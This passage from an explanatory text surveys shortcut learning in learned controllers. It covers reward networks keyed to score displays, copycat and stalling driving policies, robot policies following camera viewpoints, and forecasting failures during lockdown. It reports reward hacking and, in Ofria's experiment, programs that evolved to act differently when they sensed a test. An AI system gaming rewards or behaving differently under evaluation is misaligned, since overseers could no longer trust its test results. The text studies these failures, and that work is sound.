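When engineers can't write down what they want as a formula, they can train a neural network to compute the reward, but that network can also learn a shortcut. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, trained such networks to predict from the screen when a player earns a point in an Atari game. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the score display affected the prediction more consistently than any other part of the screen. Any change in the digits meant that the player had just scored, so the network could predict the reward without recognizing the numbers.

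In Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, the network attended to the ball rather than the score. The displayed score changes one step after the reward, too late to help with the prediction. When the researchers removed the score from the screen, the Breakout network's predictions stayed the same, while the Seaquest network's became much noisier.

The noise did less harm than one might expect. Agents trained on the Seaquest network's rewards earned 712 points with the score displayed and 540 without it. The scores of agents trained on the game's true rewards fell further, from 1,746 to 934. A faulty reward function can still lead to tolerable behaviour if its errors don't change which actions look best.

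In another example from the paper, an agent on a small grid earned 1 point for reaching a goal square, which disappeared from view when the agent stood on it. The learned reward function gave about 1 point whenever no goal was visible, whether or not the agent had reached one. When the researchers deleted the goal from the picture, the function still gave about 1, and when they added a second goal, it gave about 0 to an agent that had just reached the first. Agents trained on this function still did almost as well as those trained on the true reward, even in a grid with two goals. But the fault could become serious if the grid contained an object that destroyed goals, because the function would reward the agent for going to that object.

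Such an agent would be reward hacking because of a shortcut in the reward function. To fix the reward function, the engineers would have to retrain the reward network on examples that distinguish reaching a goal from the goal disappearing.

### Games and real plants

Games are more repeatable than most of the machinery that engineers want to control. Machado and colleagues doubt that memorization would work outside the simulator, because in most real problems nobody can reproduce an exact sequence of situations and actions. The Sonic and Atari results therefore probably overstate how well a timer can do in a real plant. A station, for example, never gets the same crowd twice, so a memorized fan schedule could never be exactly right. But it could still pass a trial if the usual crowd at 8:30 is close enough to the actual one on most days.

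The Pong shortcut can work in less repeatable conditions, because it depends on another machine that responds to the same thing as the agent. Many plants have such machines. Suppose the station's escalators speed up when people step onto them. A fan controller could judge the crowd from the escalators alone. This would work on ordinary days and on the night of a late football match, until somebody set the escalators to run at a constant speed.

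## Audits of driving and robot policies

Driving policies can always use the car's own recent motion as a cue. Cars mostly keep doing what they were doing a moment ago, so a policy can predict the driver's next action quite well without any information about the road. Policies for robot arms can use other cues, such as a camera position that is correlated with one task. Researchers have found both kinds of policy relying on such cues, although in the robot studies they often created the correlation themselves.

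In the Grand Theft Auto V experiment by Wang and others, the policy that received the car's recent path predicted recorded driving better but crashed more often. De Haan and colleagues reproduce fuller results. On held-out recordings, the policy with the path had a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts) of 0.834, against 0.989 for the policy without it. When the policies drove, the one with the path covered about half the distance (144.92, against 268.95) and averaged 6.49 collisions, against 3.38. The collision counts varied widely (standard deviations of 5.72 and 2.55), so their exact ratio means little.

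### The copycat problem

A single camera image doesn't show how fast things are moving, so engineers often give a driving policy several recent images. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) explain in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* how the extra images can make the policy drive worse.

If a driver waits at a red light for 30 seconds and then drives for 30 seconds after it turns green, a recording with ten frames a second contains 300 "brake" actions followed by 300 "throttle" actions. A policy that repeats the previous action is wrong only once, when the light changes, so it is about 99.8% accurate. The policy doesn't need the previous action as an input, because it can infer that action by comparing the last two frames.

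As in the brake-light example, no human driver is there to release the brake when the policy drives on the road, so the policy keeps braking and the car never moves. Wen and colleagues call this the copycat problem. They expect it when an expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and the policy can easily recover past actions from its observations.

Researchers tested whether cloned policies for six simulated robots were copying their own previous actions. The policies saw the positions of the joints at the last two moments but not their speeds, and the researchers did not add the previous action as a planted cue. They trained a separate network to predict each policy's next action from its previous nine. If a policy was copying itself, its actions should be easier to predict than the expert's, and they were for all six robots. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the average squared prediction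 error was 0.0011 for the cloned policy and 0.0086 for the expert. One two-legged robot fell because its right knee stayed extended when it should have bent, and some cloned policies for HalfCheetah never started to move.

The more predictable policies also tended to earn less of the expert's reward. That alone is weak evidence that copying the previous action causes poor control, because a robot that has fallen over may repeat itself too. A better test is to discourage the copying and see whether the robot improves. Wen and colleagues did this by training the network to discard information about the previous action that the next action didn't share. On Hopper, the average reward rose from 293 to 683, even though the error in predicting the expert's next action on held-out data became more than ten times as large.

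On five of the six robots, policies that received observations from two moments did better than policies that received only one, because the extra observation also contains information about speed. Removing this history would lose that information along with the cue.

### The inertia problem

A driving policy that receives no past observations can still get stuck at a traffic light if its inputs include the car's current speed. The policy in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) received one camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command such as "turn left". It needed the speed because whether to accelerate or brake depends on how fast the car is going.

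A car that has stopped at a light stays there for many recorded frames and pulls away in only a few, so in the training data a speed of zero nearly always accompanies no throttle. The policy learns not to press the throttle when its speed is zero, so once it has stopped for any reason, it stays stopped. Codevilla and colleagues call this the inertia problem.

They tested it in CARLA, a driving simulator, and counted a failure as inertia if the car stood still with no throttle for at least the last 8 seconds before time ran out. All their training data came from one town. The table compares policies trained on 10 and 100 hours of driving and tested on empty streets. Timeouts include cars that stalled.

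| Test conditions | Success, 10 hours | Success, 100 hours | Timeouts, 10 hours | Timeouts, 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training town and weather | 97.3% | 96.3% | 1.3% | 2.3% |
| New weather | 98.7% | 98.7% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| New town | 66.0% | 72.3% | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| New town and weather | 90.7% | 55.3% | 4.0% | 42.0% |

With ten times as much data, the policy timed out ten times as often in the new town with new weather. It also ran a larger share of red lights there (78%, against 64%), so it hadn't become more careful about traffic lights. Codevilla and colleagues blame the data, which grew much more in quantity than in variety. Most driving consists of a few simple behaviours, and more hours mainly add more examples of them.

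The table shows no such jump in the new town with familiar weather, where the larger dataset helped. Chance in training may explain part of the difference. Two policies that differed only in their random seed failed in different ways, one by running into other vehicles and the other by stopping too much. But in a separate comparison, with four training runs for each amount of data, stalling also became more common with more data.

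Stalls and crashes have to be counted together. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) points out that a policy that uses more throttle will stall less but hit other cars more, so it adds the two rates into a single error rate. It also uses a stricter test for inertia, which requires almost zero speed for at least 15 seconds before the timeout, so its rates aren't directly comparable with those of Codevilla and colleagues.

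### Causal confusion or covariate shift?

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, accept that these failures happen but reject the causal explanation and attribute them to covariate shift. In covariate shift, a policy receives some inputs more often in use than in training, while the right response to each input stays the same. They argue that feedback causes this shift. A policy that brakes by mistake then observes that it has been braking, so it brakes again and moves further from anything the human driver did.

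Such mistakes can add up quickly. Suppose a policy errs at 0.1% of the steps in a 1,000-step drive. If it recovers each time, it makes about one mistake per drive. If it never recovers from the first mistake, it does the wrong thing for about 370 steps on average. In the worst case, the number of wrong steps grows with the square of the drive's length.

Spencer and colleagues object to de Haan and colleagues' account of the confounder, which in the causal graph is the previous observation together with the previous action. A confounder misleads a learner when it is hidden, but Spencer and colleagues could find no hidden one in those experiments. Without one, p(*a* | *x*) and p(*a* | do(*x*)) are equal, where *x* is everything the policy observes. Behaviour cloning will then find the expert's rule if the network can express it and the data are unlimited and cover every combination of inputs.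 On this view, the failures come from too little data or an unsuitable network.

Spencer and colleagues also question some of the evidence. They cloned experts on seven standard tasks, using 25 demonstrations for each, and the clones mostly scored close to the experts. On Hopper the clone scored 3,258 and the expert 3,554; on MountainCar the scores were −107.8 and −99.6. They also repeated experiments in which earlier papers, including that of de Haan and colleagues, had reported weak cloning, and got reasonable results with better optimization and different networks. Poor training may therefore explain some of the reported failures, but it doesn't explain why adding the previous action made a policy worse when the network and the demonstrations stayed the same.

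The two explanations predict different results from unlimited data. Enough varied data should fix the failure if the policy can observe everything that influenced the expert, but the failure will remain, as Spencer and colleagues agree, if something hidden influenced both the expert and the policy's inputs. To tell these cases apart, researchers could have a second person press the brake at random during the demonstrations, so that every combination of road and recent action occurs, and then train on more and more of the recordings. They would also need to try larger networks, because a network that can't express the expert's rule will fail with any amount of data.

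More data made the stalling cars worse, but those data came from a single town and lacked variety, so they didn't meet Spencer and colleagues' condition, and the result doesn't count against their claim. The expert in that study was also a program that knew the exact position of every vehicle and pedestrian, which the policy's camera could not always show. Either the lack of variety or this difference in information could explain the result.

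Both sides would predict the same accident in the station. With an exact people-counter, nothing is hidden, but the records contain no case of a full platform with the clock at 2:30. They differ on the remedy, since Spencer and colleagues want to correct for the shift with a simulator instead of asking the expert more questions.

### Scoring policies on recorded drives

Replay evaluation can't detect a copycat or a stalling car, because the recorded human driver always gets the car moving again. Codevilla and colleagues noted in 2019 that policies that do well on recorded data may not drive well. Researchers still went on to compare many driving systems by replay on nuScenes, a collection of drives recorded in Boston and Singapore. Each system predicts the car's path for the next three seconds, and the main score is the distance between that path and the one the human drove.

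A car's current motion alone predicts its path over the next three seconds well. A car going straight at 10 metres per second will travel about 30 metres in that time. If the driver is gently accelerating at 0.2 metres per second squared, assuming constant speed gives an error of only 0.9 metres. Most nuScenes scenes are simple ones like this.

In 2023, Jiang-Tian Zhai and colleagues at Baidu trained a small driving network on only the car's past path, speed, acceleration and navigation command, with no camera or laser scanner. Its distance error was about 20% lower than that of systems that used sensor data about the road. Those systems did better on predicted collisions. A policy with no view of the road could therefore lead on the main score, just as a timer can do well on a benchmark for walking robots.

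Newer benchmarks changed both the scenes and the scoring. NAVSIM (2024) leaves out scenes in which continuing at the same speed works well. It simulates the predicted path for four seconds and checks whether the car collides, leaves the road or fails to make progress. The other cars still follow the recording, and the policy can't revise its path during that time. Bench2Drive (2024) has the policy drive short routes in CARLA, each built around one situation, such as another car cutting in. The speed the policy observes results from its own actions, so a car that stalls stays stalled and fails the route.

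### Robots trained on separate collections

Robot arms increasingly run on vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera pictures and a written instruction into movements. Developers train them on large sets of demonstrations. The best known, Open X-Embodiment, combines more than a million recordings from many separate collections. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) told three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment to put a spoon on a towel in a simulator. All three instead reached for a can of Coke, following a task from a different collection than the spoon task.

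Each collection in Open X-Embodiment is fairly uniform, and the collections have little in common. Most contain fewer than ten distinct tasks, and only 165 of the 182,158 tasks appear in more than one collection. Xing and colleagues argue that this structure creates shortcuts even if every laboratory is careful.

Suppose a dataset consists of two equally large collections. Let *u* be what matters for the task, such as the object and the instruction, and let *v* be something irrelevant, such as the camera's viewpoint. Within each collection, *u* and *v* are independent. But if the collections share no objects and no viewpoints, the viewpoint reveals which collection a recording came from, and that narrows down the object. Xing and colleagues measure the resulting link by normalized mutual information, which is 0 when *u* and *v* are independent and 1 when each determines the other:

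link = 4 / (*D* + 4)

Here *D*, the total diversity within the collections, is the sum of the entropies (in bits) of *u* and *v* over all collections. If each collection has one object and one viewpoint, *D* is 0 and the link is 1. If each has four equally common objects and four equally common viewpoints, every entropy is 2 bits, so *D* is 8 and the link falls to 1/3.

This diversity dilutes the shortcut but doesn't remove it. The viewpoint still gives exactly one bit of information about the object, namely which collection it belongs to. The measure falls only because identifying the object now takes more information.

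The collections have to overlap for the shortcut to disappear. Xing and colleagues give an upper bound on the link that shrinks as the collections share more objects and viewpoints, and reaches zero when they share all of them. But the bound holds only if the shared items are equally common in both collections. Suppose that 90% of the recordings in one collection show a cup and 90% use the left camera, while 90% in the other show a bowl and 90% use the right camera. Both objects and both cameras appear in both collections, so the bound is zero. Yet guessing the object from the camera alone could be correct 82% of the time.

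How much the collections differ from one another may also matter. In Open X-Embodiment, the images differ more between collections than the instructions do. During training, the weight on an input changes faster when that input varies over a larger range, as with the clock in the fan example, so a policy may learn to rely on the scene before it learns to use the instructions.

Xing and colleagues tested for shortcut learning in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm does household tasks. In training, they paired one range of viewpoints with some bowl positions and a second range with others, then swapped the pairings for the test. Three policies failed completely when each range was narrow and the two were far apart. Widening the ranges or moving them closer together weakened the shortcut and eventually produced some successes. The policies stopped following the viewpoint before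 they learned to do the right task, so a policy with a success rate of zero may no longer be using the shortcut.

More variety can also make things worse. In one test, the researchers increased the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own viewpoint, so each viewpoint identified a task exactly. The success rate of one policy, MiniVLA, dropped to zero.

The researchers then repeated the test with a real arm and π0, a VLA from Physical Intelligence. The arm put a tissue bag on a plate in 20 demonstrations filmed by the left camera, and moved a snack bag in another 20 filmed by the right camera. Both bags were always on the table. In the test, they swapped the cameras and scored each attempt from 0 to 1 by how clearly the arm went for the wrong bag.

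| Training data | Success with cameras swapped | Shortcut score |
|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 20% | 0.60 |
| With a third object, filmed by both cameras | 75% | 0 |
| With computer-generated views from the other camera | 55% | 0.15 |

The demonstrations with the third object paired the same instruction with both cameras. None showed how to move the snack bag as seen from the left, yet they were enough to stop the arm from relying on the viewpoint. However, the researchers ran only ten trials per condition, and the extra demonstrations may have helped simply by giving the policy more training.

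### Moved objects and changed instructions

The standard LIBERO test has much the same weakness as a held-out test, because its scenes closely resemble the demonstrations. Two benchmarks from October 2025 alter the standard test. LIBERO-PRO changes the objects, their starting positions, the instructions and the surroundings. Models that scored over 90% on the standard test scored 0% under the combined changes. LIBERO-Plus makes seven kinds of change, including to the camera's viewpoint, the robot's starting pose, the lighting and the wording of the instruction. Modest changes to the viewpoint or the starting pose reduced success rates from 95% to below 30%.

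Unfamiliar scenes could explain these drops, so tests that change the instructions reveal more about shortcut learning. Rewording the instructions in LIBERO-Plus had little effect on performance, and further tests suggested that the models largely ignored the instructions. In LIBERO-PRO, models made the same movements when the instruction was nonsense, and kept trying to grasp when an irrelevant item had replaced the target. In the original benchmark, the scene alone was usually enough to identify the task.

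Those scores are for models from 2025. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, picked three LIBERO-Plus tasks with altered viewpoints and starting poses because a strong VLA, π0.5, did especially badly on them. On one of these, putting a mug in a microwave, OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra succeeded 94.8% of the time. After people corrected some of its failures and the researchers added those corrections to its prompt, it reached 99.6%. These figures cover only one task, but they show that at least one model can now succeed despite altered viewpoints.

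### Visual cues against written instructions

A stricter test makes the scene conflict with the instruction, so the robot's movement shows which one it follows. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained VLAs on pairs of tasks, each with its own visual cue, then swapped the cues. They measured how often the robot succeeded at the instructed task and how often it attempted the task that matched the cue, which they call the shortcut rate.

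Measuring the shortcut rate separately from the success rate helps distinguish between kinds of failure. In a LIBERO test with two very different camera viewpoints, π0 had a success rate of 0% and a shortcut rate of 99%. SmolVLA, a much smaller model, succeeded only 10% of the time, but its shortcut rate was 0%. It attempted the correct task but usually failed to complete it.

Both models had learned from the same demonstrations, so the data alone don't determine whether a VLA takes a shortcut. Replacing the part of SmolVLA that interprets images and text with an older version raised the shortcut rate to 45%. A replacement that scored better on general benchmarks also made the model more prone to the shortcut.

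The researchers blocked information from pictures, words or other sources at one layer of the network at a time to see where the cue entered. In the early layers, the pictures shifted the planned movement toward the cue's task. In SmolVLA, later layers used the instruction to shift it back, while in π0 this correction was weak or absent. A VLA can therefore be robust even if the cue affects its early layers, provided that later layers use the instruction to correct the movement.

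Their remedy, called task scrubbing, adds a small classifier during training that predicts the task from the processed image. Training also adjusts the VLA's image-processing part to make these predictions fail. Scrubbing never removes the task information completely, and a new classifier trained afterwards could still identify the task. But the visual signal keeps changing during training, so the written instruction becomes the more reliable cue. The table gives the averages of three training runs on the LIBERO test, before and after scrubbing. SmolVLA-V1 is the version with the older component.

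| Model | Success, cue and instruction conflict | Shortcut rate | Success, cue and instruction agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 10% → 73% | 0% → 0% | 62% → 74% |
| SmolVLA-V1 | 4% → 64% | 45% → 0% | 37% → 66% |
| MiniVLA | 0% → 26% | 100% → 0% | 50% → 44% |
| π0 | 0% → 48% | 99% → 0% | 70% → 69% |
| π0.5 | 0% → 28% | 100% → 28% | 66% → 45% |

The average for π0.5 doesn't show how much the results differed between its three training runs. Scrubbing worked in two of them, but in the third the model still followed the cue about 90% of the time and also became worse at the tasks under familiar conditions.

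In another simulator, the cue was a brown or white background. After scrubbing, π0's success rate rose from 0% to 62% on conflicting cases and fell from 94% to 85% on familiar ones. The success rate of π0.5 rose from 0% to 39% on conflicting cases and fell from 97% to 57% on familiar ones.

The researchers also trained a real two-armed robot to put a cup on the left or right. In training, a purple cup always went left and a green one right, and in one version a blue towel lay in the background whenever the cup was purple. With cup colour as the only cue, scrubbing raised success on cases where the instruction conflicted with the cue from 77.5% to 95% for SmolVLA and from 57.5% to 87.5% for SmolVLA-V1. With the towel added, SmolVLA improved from 47.5% to 92.5%, while SmolVLA-V1 went from following the cues every time to following the instruction every time. Each figure comes from a single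 training run.

A practical difficulty with the method is choosing how strongly to scrub, because the right strength differed between models and tasks. Gerigk and colleagues chose it partly by checking success on cases where cue and instruction conflicted, but engineers who don't know the cue can't construct such cases. The researchers say that no one has yet found a reliable way to set the strength from ordinary cases. They also tested only two tasks at a time.

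When researchers directly penalized π0's attention to images, the instruction's measured influence on the planned movement rose above 90%, but the model still took the shortcut 68% of the time.

### A correction module that copies the operator

A shortcut can also arise when engineers try to repair a robot that already works. Guo and colleagues keep a large model unchanged and add a small correction module. When the robot is about to fail, a human operator takes over, and the module is trained on the difference between the operator's action and the model's. Afterwards, the robot carries out the model's action plus the module's correction.

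It seems natural to show the module the action that it has to correct. Guo and colleagues prove that this makes its learning problem identical to plain behaviour cloning. Let *b* be the base model's action, *h* the operator's action and Δ the module's output. The module's target is *h* − *b*, so its error is

Δ − (*h* − *b*) = (*b* + Δ) − *h*

The right-hand side is the error of a policy that outputs *b* + Δ and is trained to copy the operator directly. If the module receives *b* and can learn any function of its inputs, every correction rule corresponds to exactly one cloning rule with the same error, and vice versa, so adding *b* to the best correction gives the best clone.

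Suppose the operator's action is 10 and the base model's action, *b*, is 12. The module could learn to subtract 2, which would preserve whatever the base model does well. It could also learn to output 10 − *b*, which cancels the base model's action. The robot then does 10 whatever the base model outputs, and that 10 is the prediction of a small network trained on a handful of takeovers.

Guo and colleagues say that no amount of data removes this equivalence. Cloning the operator would work well with enough varied data, though. The harm comes from replacing a capable model with a clone trained on very little data.

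They withhold the base model's action and give the module only the size of the intended step, along with the pictures and the robot's position. In theory, the theorem's problem remains, because the base model works out its action from the same pictures and position. For a fixed instruction, a sufficiently powerful module could work out the action too and cancel it as before. Withholding the action helps because a small module can't easily do that, but experiments are needed to show whether it helps enough.

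Guo and colleagues tested this in a simulated task in which a robot has to place a soft pad on a target area. Coverage measures how well the pad and the target overlap.

| Version | Success | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 57.5% | 39.3% |
| With a module that receives the base action | 40.0% | 50.9% |
| With a module that doesn't | 95.0% | 80.4% |

Giving the module the base action as an input made the robot less successful than it was with no module. In many of the failures, the gripper hovered above the target and moved slightly back and forth until time ran out. Coverage still improved, so the module had learned something, but far less than it learned without the extra input.

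Two hours of human corrections raised π0.5's average success rate at inserting plugs into sockets on a real robot from 10.0% to 53.3%. Retraining the whole model with the same amount of human work raised it only to 20.0%. Each average covers 30 attempts, ten with each of three plug types. The 53.3% is for the complete method, which includes improvements besides withholding the base action, such as removing the effect of the operator's slower pace from the training targets. In the simulated task, leaving out that adjustment alone reduced success from 95.0% to 77.5%, so withholding the base action probably accounts for only part of the gain on the real robot.

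## Evidence from systems in use

Unlike the researchers in the experiments and audits described so far, most engineers don't look for shortcuts, so they usually learn about one only after something has gone wrong. The evidence from such cases ranges from a story with no known source to published records of power-grid forecasts that suddenly got worse.

### The tank story

The story of the network that was meant to find tanks but learned the weather is the most repeated evidence, and also the weakest. Branwen and several others spent more than five years looking for a primary source and never found one.

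The versions of the tank story that Branwen collected differ in almost every detail. The tanks are American, Soviet or made of plywood, and the photographs are taken from a satellite, from an aircraft or on the ground. In some versions the network has learned to detect clouds, shadows or the time of day, and in others a difference in how two rolls of film were developed. The researchers discover the mistake within hours, during a demonstration for officers, or when robot tanks start shooting at everything. One person remembered hearing a version in 1984 that was about pigeons. The citations usually lead back to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. He and Stuart Dreyfus called the story a "legend" in a 1992 article, but he left that word out of a book published the same year.

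The tank story probably began with a question from Edward Fredkin, who described the exchange in a 2013 email to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. At a meeting in Los Angeles about fifty years earlier, a speaker had shown how a network could learn to detect tanks in a picture. Fredkin said that the picture with the tanks was obviously from a sunny day and the one without them from a cloudy day, so the network might only have learned to tell bright from dim. He did not claim that anyone checked this explanation.

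Branwen thinks the talk was about a project at Philco-Ford, where Laveen Kanal and a colleague built a tank detector for aerial photographs. Their group was already experimenting with a filter that keeps the differences between neighbouring points and discards overall brightness. If that was the project, the network may have been unable to make the famous mistake of relying on brightness. Kanal later wrote that the method worked well enough for the US Army to classify the final reports, which may be why nobody corrected the story in print.

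The tank story is therefore no evidence that a network made this error, but some networks have made it. Branwen quotes the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, whose students photographed 54 kinds of insect for a recognition program. They photographed one box at a time, and each box held a single kind. The insects were in alcohol, where different bubbles formed on different days, so the bubbles differed from one kind to the next. The program did surprisingly well, but a saliency map showed that it was using the bubbles and ignoring the insects. This account is much better evidence than the tank story because it comes from the person who made the mistake and explains how he found it.

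Branwen also argues that if the problem were serious and common, people could point to plenty of real systems that it had made useless, and wouldn't need to repeat a fiction. But that assumes failures become public. A company that finds such a fault in its own product can fix it without telling anyone, and nobody has much reason to examine a controller while the cue it follows still works. The shortage of public examples is therefore weak evidence about how common the problem is.

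### A bridge without grass

One early failure happened on a real road in 1991, when Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, was using behaviour cloning to teach a Humvee to steer. On each trip, he drove for a few minutes while a neural network learned to match his steering to the camera picture, and then he let the network drive. On one trip, all seemed well until the Humvee approached a bridge and suddenly swerved to one side. Pomerleau grabbed the wheel just in time to avoid a crash. He described the incident to the journalist Davide Castelvecchi for Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* (2016), which first appeared in Nature.

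Back in the laboratory, he tested how the network responded to many different images. It had been using the grass beside the road to judge the road's direction, and the bridge had no grass.

A network that steers by roadside grass can follow a bend it has never seen, because grass runs along the edge of many roads. But grass doesn't determine where the road goes, and a few minutes of training drives may not include any road without it.

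The two cues also fail differently, because a stopped clock still looks like a clock but a bridge looks unlike anything in the training pictures. Some of the swerve could therefore be a reaction to an unfamiliar scene, as with the repainted rooms in the experiment by Hoftijzer and colleagues. The evidence that the grass was responsible comes from Pomerleau's laboratory tests, but the article gives no measurements from them. There was also no second network, trained on roads with and without grass, for comparison.

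The case became known because the failure was sudden and dangerous, and because the man at the wheel was writing a thesis partly about what such networks learn. If the network had only drifted a little on gravel roads, a driver might have nudged the wheel and forgotten about it. We can't estimate how common shortcuts are from reports like this, because they leave out both controllers that follow an incidental cue without causing harm and controllers that don't follow one.

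### Food, poison, food, poison

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from the work of more than 50 researchers. In digital evolution, a computer generates many slightly different programs, scores them, and makes altered copies of the best ones. The programs often scored well in ways the researchers hadn't intended.

Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune wanted to evolve networks that could learn during their lifetimes which objects were food and which were poison. They presented each object several times, and rewarded or punished the network for eating it. They changed which objects were edible in every generation, so that the networks couldn't inherit the answer.

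The researchers were surprised that some of the best networks had almost no connections and used little of their sensory input. These networks still ate the food and left the poison, because the researchers had always presented the two alternately. A network didn't need an internal rhythm to follow this pattern. It could rely on its last reward, refusing the next object after food and eating it after poison. This strategy stopped working once the researchers randomized the order.

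Dietterich drew the same lesson from his insects: "always randomize even if you don't know what you are controlling for". Randomizing can break a correlation that nobody has noticed, whereas an intervention test works only on a cue that someone has thought of. But engineers can randomize only what they control, which includes the order of photographs or test objects but not the timing of a city's rush hours.

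A system can also use signs that it is being tested as a cue. Charles Ofria was studying self-copying programs and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy faster. After each mutation, he measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted any mutant that was faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed level for a while, then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs.

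Ofria then gave the test environment the same random inputs as the normal one. This helped, but the programs began to vary whether they performed the tasks that sped up their copying. A program that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying speeds along each line of descent and deleting programs that copied themselves faster than their ancestors.

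The same thing could happen to an acceptance test for a station controller. If engineers keep selecting controllers by their results on one fixed set of recordings, any difference between those recordings and ordinary days can become a cue.

### Errors in the simulator

Many controllers learn in a simulator before running a real machine, and they can come to depend on the simulator's errors. Lehman and colleagues describe simulated creatures, evolved by Karl Sims, that swam unrealistically fast by rapidly twitching small parts of their bodies. The simulator calculated fast movements inaccurately, and the errors pushed the creatures forward.

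A later case involved soft robots in a simulator that used longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. Evolution produced robots with only a few cells. Their undersides sank into the ground between steps, and the simulator pushed them out again, so the robots vibrated across the floor. The researchers had to change the simulator's time steps, set a minimum body size and add damping where the robots touched the ground.

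A controller that moves a simulated robot by sinking it into the ground has a different problem from one that follows an incidental cue. Inside the simulator, sinking makes the robot move, so the controller depends on a true cause of its reward, but that cause doesn't exist anywhere else. An intervention test inside the simulator would confirm that sinking matters, so revealing the problem would require a more accurate simulator or a physical robot.

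A simulator can also contain an incidental cue. Branwen quotes an anecdote from the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles, who warns that it may be apocryphal. American soldiers had trained on simulators in which a destroyed tank always shot out flames. In the 1991 Gulf War, they fired four or five times as much ammunition as they needed at some Iraqi tanks, supposedly because no flames appeared, although a real tank can be out of action without burning.

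Training on real hardware avoids simulator errors, but the resulting system can still depend on incidental conditions. In 1996, Adrian Thompson used evolution to configure a real chip to distinguish a low tone from a high one. According to Branwen, the design relied on parts of the chip that weren't connected to the rest of the circuit. It worked perfectly only within the range of room temperatures that occurred during the two weeks of evolution, about 10°C wide, and it did worse when Thompson moved it to another part of the chip.

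### The 2020 lockdowns

Power companies usually forecast the next day's electricity demand from the weather, recent consumption, the hour, the day of the week and public holidays. The hour and the weekday are proxies for what people are doing, and they work because people commute, open shops and cook dinner at regular times. The lockdowns of spring 2020 changed those routines across whole countries, so the hour and the weekday no longer indicated people's activity as reliably as before.

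Grid operators use the models' forecasts to decide which power stations to run and how much reserve to keep. A bad forecast therefore leads to bad decisions unless someone corrects it, even though the forecasting models are not controllers.

*Using Mobility for Electrical Load Forecasting During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Chen, Yang and Zhang, 2020) compares published day-ahead forecasts for randomly selected days in April 2019 and April 2020. California's forecasts were 1.28% too high in 2019 and 5.39% too high in 2020. Germany's were 3.51% too low in 2019 and 2.49% too high in 2020. The German error became smaller, but it shifted six percentage points toward overestimation, as one would expect if the forecasts missed a fall in activity.

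Part of each change could be ordinary variation, because the comparison covers one month in each year and has no similar region without a lockdown. But people in both places had been staying at home for more than a month, and the forecasters had already adjusted their methods by hand. The errors might have been larger without those adjustments.

*Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (2020), by Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude of the electricity company EDF, reports that the type of model EDF mainly relies on usually has an error of about 1% in France. In the first few weeks of the lockdown, the error was about 5%, and experts had to correct the forecasts.

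The model that Obst and colleagues describe also uses demand from a day and a week earlier, so it should have partly followed the fall, but that may not be enough. Suppose recent demand has 60% of the weight in a forecast, and the calendar and the weather have the other 40%. If demand drops from 100 to 85 and stays there, the part based on the calendar and the weather stays at 100. The forecast then settles at 0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 100 = 91, which is about 7% too high, for as long as the lockdown lasts.

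Other details suggest that the weekday was a large part of the problem. In France and Italy, the daily pattern of demand became more like that of a normal Saturday. When Chen and colleagues tested a standard network trained on data from 2018 and 2019, it did better at weekends than on weekdays. One makeshift remedy was to label every day as a weekend day in a forecasting model's input, but this helped only a little.

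Chen and colleagues then added a more direct measure of activity, the mobility data published by Google and Apple. These data were based on people's locations and requests for directions, and showed how much people were travelling, shopping and going to work. They trained their own models for 12 regions in the United States and Europe and tested them on the first half of May 2020. The table gives the average error for five of the regions.

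| Region | Trained on 2018–2019 | Trained on February–April 2020 | Same months, with mobility data |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 8.51% | 7.77% | 5.97% |
| Boston | 6.55% | 15.26% | 4.38% |
| Chicago | 14.44% | 17.92% | 4.08% |
| Germany | 7.73% | 7.77% | 6.24% |
| France | 22.71% | 8.31% | 5.93% |

The models in the last two columns were trained on the same months, so comparing them shows the effect of the mobility data. Adding that data reduced the error in all 12 regions. Training on recent months without the mobility data gave a lower error than the old model in only five regions.

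The next version of the system was worse in seven of the 12 regions. This is relevant to another of Branwen's arguments, that dataset bias tends to limit itself because a system's mistakes become training examples for its next version. In this case, the next version had only two and a half months of training data, and its inputs still didn't include a direct measure of what people were doing.

Ruan, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Access Data and Toolbox for Tracking COVID-19 Impact on Power Systems*, found much the same in New York City. They tested three types of forecasting model, first unchanged, then updated with new observations, then with an added correction based on mobility data.

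| Model | Before lockdown | During lockdown | Updated | With mobility data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 3.10% | 8.63% | 8.73% | 5.25% |
| Random forest | 2.84% | 8.20% | 8.20% | 6.15% |
| Support vector machine | 4.54% | 10.79% | 10.69% | 6.84% |

But new data can be enough if the model adapts quickly. Obst and colleagues brought the French error close to its normal level without adding inputs, using methods that let a model's coefficients change rapidly after a sudden break. So Branwen's argument may hold for a system that quickly stops relying on the old relationship, but not for one that gives new observations little weight.

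Mobility data are also a cue, though a more direct one than the calendar. If people went back to their offices but no longer used their phones for directions, the data would mislead forecasters. An input can also improve a forecast without being a cause of what it predicts. When Ruan and colleagues gave the neural network the electricity price instead of mobility data, its error fell to 6.22%, although the low prices were probably more a result of the fall in demand than a cause of it.

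Unlike the engineers in the subway story, the forecasters knew that their models used the calendar. Their errors were around 1% to 3% in normal times, so they had little reason to look for a better measure of activity.

### The hour of a blood test

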